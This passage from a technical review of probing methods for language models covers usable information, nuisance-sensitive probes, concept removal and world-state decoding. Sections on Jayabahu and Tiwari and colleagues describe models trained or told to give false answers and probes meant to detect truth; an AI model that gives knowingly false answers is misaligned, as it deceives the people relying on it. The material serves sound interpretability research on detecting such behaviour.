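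Pimentel and colleagues tried this with large probes in eleven languages, comparing BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed embedding. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five languages. It provided more about grammatical links in all eleven, but by at most 12%. In some languages BERT appeared to provide less information about parts of speech than fastText, which the theory rules out. This happened because a probe trained on limited data can't extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that research should focus on how easy information is to extract, and that nobody had yet properly defined ease of extraction.

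Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but only the original is any use to a reader without the key. They measured usable information instead, a quantity introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). You first choose a family V of probes, such as all linear ones, and then calculate

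I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

H_V(Z | h) is the lowest average value of −log p(label | hidden state) that any probe in the family can achieve, and H_V(Z) is the lowest average value without access to the hidden state. No linear probe can break a good cipher, so decrypting a document increases its usable information. A network can likewise make a property easier to read, even though it can't add information about that property.

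A year after the original argument, two of the same researchers, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), also changed the measure. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* defines information by what a learner can extract after seeing a limited number of examples. Under this definition, processing can help or hurt. With very few examples, learners that used BERT's long lists of numbers did worse than learners that ignored them.

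So the two sides largely agree that a probe's score reflects how easily information can be extracted from a hidden state. This is sensible, but it means that a hidden state has no single amount of usable information. The amount depends on the family of probes and, in Pimentel and Cotterell's version, on the number of examples. Saying that a network "encodes" the chaser in a linear form means that a linear probe can recover it, which doesn't establish that the rest of the network reads its hidden states linearly.

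Measuring usable information also helps compare ELMo's two layers. Hewitt and colleagues measured what the hidden state adds to the word embedding by giving a probe both and subtracting the score of a probe that had only the embedding. By this measure, the hidden state added 0.22 bits in the first layer and 0.20 in the second. When they scored the hidden state and the embedding separately and subtracted, the hidden state's advantage fell further, from 0.20 bits to 0.16. About half of that drop was therefore information about parts of speech that the word embedding already supplied.

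### Scores that mix two concepts

A probe can pass a control task and still measure the wrong concept. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found a direction in a model's hidden states that separated reasoning tasks from memorisation tasks with 99.75% accuracy. A probe trained on random labels scored 48.75%, so memorising the labels can't explain the result. But the two groups of tasks also differed in wording and subject matter, and a classifier that used only word frequencies did well too. Random labels break the link between the hidden states and every concept, so they can't show which concept the original probe was using.

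Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explains the problem with a simple example. Let T be the target concept and N a nuisance attribute, which is a property distinct from the target that may be correlated with it in the data. In restaurant reviews, T could be whether the reviewer liked the service, and N whether they liked the food. Compare one score equal to T with another equal to T + 0.5N:

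| Review | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers often judge such scores by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

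AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½P(s₊ = s₋)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Both scores in the table have an AUROC of 1, because every review that praises the service scores higher than every review that doesn't. However, changing only the reviewer's opinion of the food changes the second score by 0.5 and leaves the first the same.

The second score works well for sorting these reviews into two groups. It becomes a problem when someone treats it as a measure of how good the service was, or uses it on less clear-cut reviews, where the food can change the result.

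#### Equally accurate probes

Klein tested how often this happens with real probes on two open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of four combinations of target and nuisance, Klein trained 70 kinds of linear probe, covering seven layers and several training methods. Each combination had 2,000 training texts, in which the nuisance matched the target 90% of the time. For example, most reviews that praised the service also praised the food.

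Klein then took new texts and compared each with an edited version in which only the nuisance had changed. People had written the edits for the restaurant reviews. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model swapped the pronouns, first names and other gendered words. In Amazon reviews, it rephrased sentences to add or remove either a negation or a mention of the writer, so that "doesn't work" became "fails". Two other checks by language models removed edits that seemed to change anything else important. Klein measured

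nuisance sensitivity = average change in score when only N changes / average difference in score between the two classes of T

A sensitivity of 0 means the edits cause no net change in the score, and 1 means they shift it as much as a change in the target would. If T and N are unrelated in the test texts, the score T + 0.5N has a sensitivity of 0.5.

The best probes had AUROCs between 0.966 and 0.998. The table shows the lowest and highest sensitivity among probes that were statistically equivalent to the best one, with an AUROC within 0.01 of it.

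| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation, such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Writer mentions themselves | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

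Two probes that are equally good at telling surgeons from nurses can therefore differ nearly fivefold in how much they respond to gender. Picking the more accurate probe doesn't reliably solve this, because among the better probes the correlation between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the texts and model. Checking that a probe responds to the target isn't enough either. All the best restaurant probes responded strongly when the opinion of the service changed, however much they responded to a change in the opinion of the food.

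The 90% match is realistic, since in the 2018 tense task the main verb's tense matched the majority tense of the sentence even more often.

#### What balanced training repairs

The correlation in the training data causes most of the problem, and it can make a probe depend on something that has no natural connection with its target. Amazon reviewers mention themselves about equally often in positive and negative reviews, whereas negation is about twice as common in negative ones. Yet when Klein made each feature match the label in 90% of training examples, the probe's typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for mentions of the writer and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

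When Klein balanced the training data so that the nuisance matched the target only half the time, the net effect nearly disappeared for the biographies and Amazon reviews, staying within 0.08 of zero. It shrank for the restaurant reviews but didn't disappear. With Qwen, changing the food still typically moved a review's score by 0.25, compared with 0.06 for synonym swaps, which are smaller edits. Changing the food raised some scores and lowered others, so the average change was only 0.07.

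One likely reason is that the models represent the two opinions in similar ways. The directions in the hidden states for liking the food and liking the service had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. Balancing the labels stops a probe from gaining accuracy by using the wrong concept, but it can't make the network store the two concepts separately.

If researchers can't balance the training data, they can still choose a better probe. Klein ranked the probes by their AUROC on only the cases where the target and nuisance disagreed, such as good service with bad food. For Qwen and the biographies, this reduced sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.13. When the choice included probes trained after removing directions associated with gender, sensitivity fell to 0.03, and AUROC fell by only 0.002. The same approach reduced the restaurant service probe's sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.34, which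 is still high.

The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The restaurant results, which show the largest effect, depend on just 86 accepted edits, and the two language models that checked the edits often gave different answers. Some accepted edits also changed the strength of an opinion. But the main point doesn't depend on these figures, because the T + 0.5N example shows that a perfect AUROC can't rule out a nuisance.

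### When two labels always agree

In Klein's correlated data, one in ten examples still separated the target from the nuisance. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, examined the case where none did.

Jayabahu used a game in which a language model's instructions state a secret bit (0 or 1). The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. It replies with one of two letters whose meanings change randomly from trial to trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

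Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the true bit, using only conversations with allies. In every one of them, the true bit is also the answer that the model is supposed to give. The researcher could call the result a "truth probe" or a "prescribed-answer probe", and the training labels would be exactly the same. On conversations with rivals, however, the two labels are always opposites, so for any such probe

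AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

In one experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it gave rivals the wrong answer every time. In conversations with rivals, the last-layer probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer and 0.006 for the truth. Someone who thought of it as a truth probe might take the low score as evidence that the network had lost track of the truth.

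Training on conversations with both allies and rivals fixes this, because the two labels then sometimes differ. A probe trained this way on the true bit had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the bit could still be decoded from them. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probe trained only on allies ranked the truth mostly correctly. The labels therefore don't determine whether a probe trained only on allies will track the truth.

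The mixed training set was about twice as large, and Jayabahu didn't test a smaller one, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the labels. Because the instructions state the bit outright, the probe may also just be reading a copy of it.

A probe for who did what to whom can have the same problem. If every training sentence is active, the chaser is always the first noun. A probe that follows word order would have an AUROC of 0 on passives, where the chaser comes second, even if the hidden states identified the chaser perfectly. Adding passives to the training data fixes this, but the probe might then learn to look for the word "by", because mixed data separate only the labels that someone thought to separate.

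### What a probe study should report

Readers need to know at least which network and layer the researchers probed, what data they used, and how they defined the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate when they classified pieces as black or white, but 99% accurate when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. The first result alone might have looked like evidence that the network didn't represent the board linearly.

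The control should match the shortcut researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from hidden states at different positions in a model's reasoning. Since some positions have higher success rates than others, a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One of the paper's controls shuffled the labels among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real probes' AUROC was on average 0.284 higher than this control's with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher with Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes were picking up more than position.

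For studies that compare two sets of texts, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires not only a control with random labels but also the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the sets. A probe must beat that classifier before its score counts as evidence of anything deeper.

Choosing examples in which single words reveal little about the concept also helps. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tested moral meaning with pairs of sentences that share a morally loaded verb and differ only in words that carry little moral meaning by themselves. A classifier based on individual words scored 0.63. The probe scored 0.85 on sentence constructions absent from its training data, which would be hard to do by recognising a few loaded words.

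Low probe scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that researchers should work out how strong a signal would have to be for their probe to detect it. If the probe could easily have missed the concept, a score near chance is not evidence that the concept is absent.

When a score is claimed to measure a concept, Klein recommends naming the plausible nuisances and reporting how much the score depends on each one while the target stays the same. Where possible, researchers should also test edits that change only the nuisance. Whether the score measures the concept is a question of construct validity, as it is for benchmarks. Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient, because a probe may still depend on a nuisance that nobody named.

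Nuisances are much harder to rule out for high-level concepts, partly because there are so many candidates. With ten nuisances that can each be present or absent, a fully balanced data set needs 2¹⁰ combinations for each of the two target classes, or 2,048 kinds of text. For part of speech, a short list of nuisances such as word identity and position may cover most of the risk, but there is no comparable list for what a character in a story intends.

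Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed for intention and four related concepts: whether a person acted voluntarily, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to do so. With their constructed stories, they trained each probe on seven types of scenario and tested it on an eighth, so it couldn't succeed just by fitting familiar plots. They also varied the five concepts systematically, but left out combinations that don't make sense for a character's role, which extra data could not supply.

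Changing only one thing in a text is also harder when that thing affects the rest of the meaning. In Klein's study, 93% of the gender edits to biographies passed both checks, but only 41% of the food edits to restaurant reviews did. In another test, on online comments, 13% of the edits that replaced references to Muslims or LGBTQ people with references to Christians or straight people passed. For example, one comment said that a baker had discriminated against a gay couple, and making the couple straight also changes the accusation.

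## Does the network use what a probe can read?

Even if a probe measures exactly the concept it is named after, the rest of the network may not use what the probe reads. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, and every later step of the network multiplies the third by zero. If that number is 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 for present-tense ones, a probe can read the tense perfectly, but changing the number would not change any output.

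Real networks can carry information they don't use. A transformer's hidden state is a running sum, so information from a word's embedding stays there unless a later update cancels it. Training rewards good predictions and usually doesn't penalise keeping information that doesn't help with them.

### Properties the task never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built training data in which a chosen property could not help a network do its task. They used MNLI, where a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a network tell the three answers apart. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

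They then probed both sets of networks with the 2018 tense task. For an LSTM that averages its hidden states, the probe's accuracy was 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on the past tense only. Guessing would give 50%. Across four kinds of network and three properties (tense, subject number and object number), the probe's accuracy after ordinary training was never more than 2.7 points higher than after the restricted training.

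Most of the information about tense came from word embeddings pretrained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training data. A probe's score can therefore reflect earlier training rather than the task a researcher is studying.

They also tried an artificial task in which the right answer depends only on whether two strings start with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* at a random later position in half the strings. Probes could detect the *c* considerably better than chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. When the hidden states were smaller, probes detected the *c* less accurately but the network did its task just as well, so networks may encode unused information partly because they have spare capacity.

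The tense experiment has two weaknesses. The rules that selected past-tense sentences agreed with the labels of the 2018 task only 89% of the time, so the selection probably included some present-tense sentences. The experiment also shows only that the networks didn't need tense, not that they ignored it. Testing whether they ignored it requires changing the hidden states and observing the effect.

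### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses parts of speech to predict words by removing information about them from its hidden states. If BERT uses this information, its predictions should get worse.

They began by training a linear probe to predict the property. Its weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the next step removes whatever each state h has in that direction:

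h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

For example, if h is (2, −1, 0.5) and w is (1, 0, 2), then w · h = 3 and w · w = 5. Subtracting 3/5 = 0.6 times w from h leaves (1.4, −1, −0.7), whose weighted sum is 1.4 − 1.4 = 0. The same procedure makes the sum 0 for every other word, so this probe can no longer tell words apart.

A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so they trained one, removed its direction as well, and repeated this until no linear probe beat always choosing the most common label by more than about one percentage point. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then passed the altered states to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because any damage to a hidden state might make the predictions worse.

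The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, which has 768 directions, with accuracies in per cent. BERT predicts about 94% of words correctly before any directions are removed because the input in this version includes the word it has to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
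| Type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags harmed BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions did. Phrase boundaries were also easy for a probe to read, but BERT predicted words slightly better without them. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.09) with the harm done by removal, though six is a small sample. The result for grammatical links tells us little, because removing them meant removing 738 of 768 directions, which ruins the predictions whichever directions are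 chosen.

Phrase boundaries are the best example here of information that a probe can read but BERT doesn't use, though removing them had no effect only in the tests where BERT could see the word. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. They also suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries before the last layer, so information that is unused at one layer may have been used at an earlier one.

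A property may matter most to a network at a different layer from the one where a probe reads it best. With the words hidden, probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, yet removing that information damaged BERT's predictions particularly around layer 3. The damage also varied by type of word. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. After the removal, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a".

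INLP itself can give misleading results. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two more precise removal methods. In two of three cases, random removal did more damage than INLP's targeted removal, which would suggest that BERT doesn't use the property. Neither of the other methods produced this result.

### What else the removal takes

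A removal test uses a probe to find the property, so the probe's mistakes affect the test. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that under certain conditions a probe will use features correlated with the concept even when the concept alone is enough to get every answer right.

Suppose a network decides whether two sentences contradict each other, and each of its hidden states consists of two numbers. The first is positive if the sentences contradict each other, and the second is positive if the pair contains a negation. The network's answer depends only on the first number. A researcher who wants to remove negation from the hidden states trains a probe that separates pairs with and without negation by the widest possible margin.

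| Sentence pair | State before removal | State after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| No contradiction, negation | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Contradiction, no negation | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| No contradiction, no negation | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The second number alone identifies negation perfectly. However, the probe with the widest gap has weights (1, 1), because the two cases that are hardest to separate also differ in the first number. Removing the direction (1, 1) stops the network from recognising the contradiction in the first row, even though the network never used negation. The removal also leaves some information about negation in the middle rows. Another round of removal would reduce all four states to (0, 0).

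Kumar and colleagues found the same problem with real text. They trained a classifier to detect contradictions in MNLI, using only pairs with the same value for negation so that it couldn't learn to rely on negation. They then used INLP to remove negation. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation. Removing random directions as a control doesn't prevent this mistake, since random directions are unlikely to line up with the feature that the task needs.

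As a further control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its word-prediction step. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, this fully restored its accuracy. This is some evidence that accuracy had dropped because BERT lost the tags, but they acknowledge that the labels may help BERT make up for other information that the removal destroyed.

Removing a property can also damage features correlated with it, which mainly weakens the conclusion that BERT uses the property. If a removal takes out too much and still doesn't hurt performance, as with the phrase boundaries, the property probably wasn't important at that point, unless the removal failed to take it out.

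Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure using completeness, which is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined for control tasks.) Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where it has to choose between "lock" and "locks". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb ("keys").

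They checked each intervention with separate probes, trained on data in which the two properties were unrelated. For a removal, the checking probe should end up undecided between singular and plural, so if p is the probability it gives to plural,

completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

A probe that still gives plural a probability of 0.8 means a completeness of 0.4. They combined the two scores as

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

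The table shows four of the six methods at their most reliable settings in BERT's last layer. Two remove the subject's number, and two try to reverse it, turning singular into plural.

| Method | Type of change | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
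| FGSM | Nonlinear reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Strengthening any of the methods eventually reduces its selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear reversals worked best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, so the large gap between them comes from reversing the property instead of removing it. Canby and colleagues point out that the subject of an English sentence can be singular or plural, but it can't lack number. Removing number may therefore create hidden states unlike any that the network or the checking probes encountered in training. If so, INLP's low completeness may be partly due to errors by the checking probes.

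BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, but at most settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time. This may be weaker evidence than it looks that BERT uses the subject's number, because the result comes from the last layer, just before BERT predicts the verb. In a grammatical sentence, a plural subject always goes with a plural verb, so the intervention may have changed BERT's choice of verb and not its record of the subject.

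### Directions and attention

A direction can affect a network's behaviour without playing the role its name suggests. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined the direction used by a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. The model was told to answer incorrectly when labelling statements true or false. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing its direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers. Despite the paper's title, the model seems to use this direction to some extent.

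The mismatch appeared when Tiwari and colleagues analysed the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder had 16,384 features. Removing the 16 whose directions were closest to the probe's changed only 6.8% of the answers. Removing 16 that were aligned with the probe and also strongly affected the model's output changed 12.1%, and removing 16 random ones changed 0.7%. Alignment is a poor guide partly because a well-aligned feature may hardly ever be active. When the researchers also took activity into account, removing 16 features changed 17.6% of the answers.

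Removing truth-related features also did not make the model more truthful. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards saying "true" rather than track whether a statement is true.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a direction that separated repeated names from new ones in a small language model, at a point in training when the model did worse than chance on a task with repeated names. The more of this direction the researchers removed, the worse the model did, which is the opposite of what they would expect if the direction caused the errors. Removing random directions made hardly any difference.

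Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small transformers on strings such as ([{}]), where predicting a closing bracket requires finding the most recent bracket still open. On the harder versions, probes could partly recover nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67), but removing this information had no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random link.

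In this simple case, the network retrieves the answer from the text when it is needed, even though a probe can find a running record in its hidden states. Further tests suggested that the attention step uses some of that record to find the right bracket. Sharma and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on subject-verb agreement. Blocking its link from the verb to the subject reduced its performance to chance in three of four training runs. Both tasks depend on retrieving a single item, though, while following a story requires combining many.

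*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a readable direction for language identity reliably changed the language in which several models wrote. Removing the direction did not completely erase the language, so the models probably store it in other places too. If a network stores a property in more than one place, it may use a direction even though removing that direction doesn't erase the property.

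### When a model's answer and the probe disagree

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared probes with models' own answers about three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it needs an action that changes something, such as making a booking. They trained linear probes on 1,600 labelled requests for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also gave each model definitions of the properties and four examples, and asked it to classify the requests.

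On 920 new requests, the probes got all three properties right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, but the models did so only 54.4% to 69.5% of the time. Choo and colleagues conclude that the information is accessible in the hidden states but that the models don't reliably express it.

Much of this gap probably comes from the extra training. A classifier that saw only which words and word pairs each request contained, and no hidden states, scored 83.3% after training on the same 1,600 examples. It also beat all four models' own answers, so a classifier can outperform a model's answers without finding any information inside the model.

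The hidden states contain information beyond the words. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes scored 58% to 62%, compared with at most 39% for classifiers that used only the text. A model might use this information to choose the right tool and still be bad at sorting requests into someone else's categories, so poor sorting doesn't show that the models ignore it. Choo and colleagues say they did not test this, and that other prompts might produce better answers.

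*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) makes a closer comparison, because the probe and the model answer the same yes-or-no question about cause and effect. In some cases where the evidence in a question contradicted common sense, a probe recovered the answer that followed from the evidence, while the model gave the commonsense one. The probe could therefore read information that would have corrected the model's answer. That information might still have influenced the model, but too weakly to change the answer.

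#### Stored pairs and new words

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a different kind of gap. Children learn that a ball is round, but they also learn a more general rule, that objects with the same name tend to share a shape. To test whether language models learn this rule, Cacioli trained small ones on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The word for a blicket's shape was always "mundi", while the words for its colour and texture varied.

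A probe recovered the shape that went with each trained noun 99.2% of the time, and the models always preferred the right shape to a wrong one for these nouns. For new nouns, the models scored between 50% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%.

The models used the stored pairs to choose the right shape for the nouns they knew, so this is not evidence that the pairs were unused. The test with new nouns is also unfair because it required the particular shape of an object the model had never encountered, which even a learner that knew the general rule would have had to guess.

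Cacioli then gave the models one example sentence about a new noun before testing them. This made the right shape more likely, but it helped about as much when the question was about a different new noun. However, training had never adjusted the new nouns' embeddings, and the models' hidden states for them were almost identical (a cosine similarity of about 0.999), so the models had almost no way to apply an example to only one noun. The study shows that a model can store pairs almost perfectly without showing any sign of a general rule, but it doesn't show that the models would have failed to apply such a rule to words they could recognise.

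Cacioli also tested the trained nouns by looking at the single most likely next word instead of comparing two options. Four of the five training runs never produced the correct shape, though they often produced some shape. This is worse than picking one of the ten shapes at random, and it is hard to reconcile with a perfect score on the two-way choice. If the figure is right, whether a model "uses" stored information depends on which output a researcher looks at.

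### Which claims need evidence of use

A network's hidden states can contain information that the network doesn't use, and sometimes a researcher only needs to know that the information is there. A company could use Choo and colleagues' probes to send requests to the right tool, whether or not the language model would have used the information. Ravichander and colleagues similarly argue that if another system will take a network's representations as input, it matters what they contain, however the information got there.

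Information that a network doesn't use can also become useful later. If McCoy and colleagues were right that BERT already had a distinction between subjects and objects, and that their extra training examples only taught it to apply that distinction, a probe could have detected the distinction before the extra training.

A good probe and controls for nuisance attributes are enough to support a claim that a layer contains information about who chased whom. We need evidence that the network uses this information before claiming that it answers "cat" because it has identified the dog as the chaser, that it represents the event in Yetman's or Harding's sense, or that it would behave differently if the information changed.

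Toneva and Wehbe mostly asked what information the layers contain. Like labelled tasks, encoding models don't show whether the network uses that information. They can show that a hidden state helps to predict brain activity, but not that the network uses what the two have in common.

In the dog and cat example, a convincing intervention would reverse the animals' roles in the hidden states and leave everything else unchanged. The model should then change its answer about which animal ran away, but not about where the chase took place. Reversing the roles is better than erasing them because a cat chasing a dog is a normal thing for a sentence to describe, unlike a chase with no chaser.

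A failure to change the answer would be harder to interpret. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes such tests for politeness and other kinds of meaning that depend on the social situation. It would treat an accurate probe with little effect on the output as evidence that the probe had picked up a confound in the data. That is possible, but the model might also represent the concept without needing it for that question, or get the answer from another copy of the concept or from the original words.

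## Can the meaning of whole situations and stories be labelled and decoded?

Labelling the events of a novel by hand is slow, and the next novel needs new labels. Researchers can avoid most of this work by generating stories from a simulated world. A program keeps a list of facts about invented rooms and objects, updates it whenever something happens, and turns each event into a sentence. Every fact on the list then has a label at every point in the text, even if no sentence states it. If a chest holds only a key and someone takes the key out, the program records that the chest is empty.

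### Facts about simulated worlds

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tried this with two worlds. In TextWorld, a text-based game, a player explores rooms, opens containers and picks things up. Alchemy has seven beakers of coloured liquid and human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing them. Li and colleagues trained BART and T5, two older transformers that read the whole input in both directions before writing a continuation, to continue texts from these worlds. They then froze both networks and trained a probe on their hidden states.

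In TextWorld, the probe takes the fact in question as one of its inputs. To ask whether a chest is open, the researchers ran the sentence "The chest is open" through the same network and averaged its hidden states to get a list f. They then averaged the hidden states for every mention of the chest in the game to get h. The probe has a trained matrix W for each possible answer a (true, false or unknown), and picks the answer with the highest score:

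score(a) = fᵀ Wₐ h

"Unknown" is a possible answer because the player may not have found out yet, for instance, whether an old key fits a door.

This design removes one reason to think situations are too numerous to label. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine into more than a million situations, but a probe only has to predict those twenty facts for each one.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the probe got every fact right, either for the whole world or for a single item (a beaker, an object or a pair of objects). The last two rows use no network.

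| Source of the prediction | TextWorld, whole world | TextWorld, single item | Alchemy, whole world | Alchemy, single item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with extra training on the world | 53.8 | 96.9 | 14.3 | 75.5 |
| T5 without extra training | 38.9 | 94.3 | 4.3 | 74.1 |
| Network with random weights | 11.3 | 74.5 | 0.4 | 64.9 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 9.7 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| Always the most common state | 1.8 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 32.4 |

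The probe recovered the complete state of TextWorld in 53.8% of cases. This is a strict test because a single wrong fact makes the whole state count as wrong. If a world had 20 items and the errors were independent, getting 96.9% of items right would give a perfect state about 53% of the time. The probe still recovered 38.9% of states when T5 had only its original training on ordinary text, so most of T5's success came from that training.

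The Alchemy results are less impressive. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, separated the easy cases from the hard ones. Each instruction affects at most two beakers, so 62.7% of the states were the same as at the start. Many others were empty beakers, which a probe can often identify from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker had contained. These easy cases made up 87.6% of the data, and the probe got 86.8% of them right. On the remaining cases, where it had to combine the starting contents with later changes, it got 3.1% right.

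Kim and Schuster report similar problems in the other experiments. The TextWorld result still looks somewhat stronger, because assuming that nothing changed gets only 9.7% of complete states right. But it isn't clear that T5 keeps a separate record for each object. When Li and colleagues tried to read facts about one object from the mentions of another object chosen at random, accuracy on single items fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%.

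Li and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. They wrote two Alchemy texts with the same starting contents, one ending by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. In the hidden states for the first text, they replaced the part describing the second beaker with the corresponding part from the other text. No real text had produced this mixture, but if the network uses its record of each beaker, it should now treat both as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts.

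This is good evidence that T5 uses the information about a beaker in its hidden states. Few probing studies show that a model uses the information they find. However, the researchers transplanted the fact that someone had drained a beaker, which is one of the easy cases. The experiment doesn't show that T5 can work out what is in a beaker after several steps and then use the answer.

### Distance and direction: the Polar Probe

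A situation also includes relations between things. The structural probe uses only distance, so it can't distinguish who chases whom. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) adds direction. In its Polar Probe, the distance between two hidden states shows whether two things are related, and the direction from one to the other shows how.

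The probe learns a matrix B and, for each type of relation r, a list of numbers p_r that represents a direction. For things i and j, it calculates

δ = B(h_i − h_j)

distance = ‖δ‖

match with relation r = (δ · p_r) / (‖δ‖ ‖p_r‖)

The last line is a cosine similarity, which runs from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (the opposite direction).

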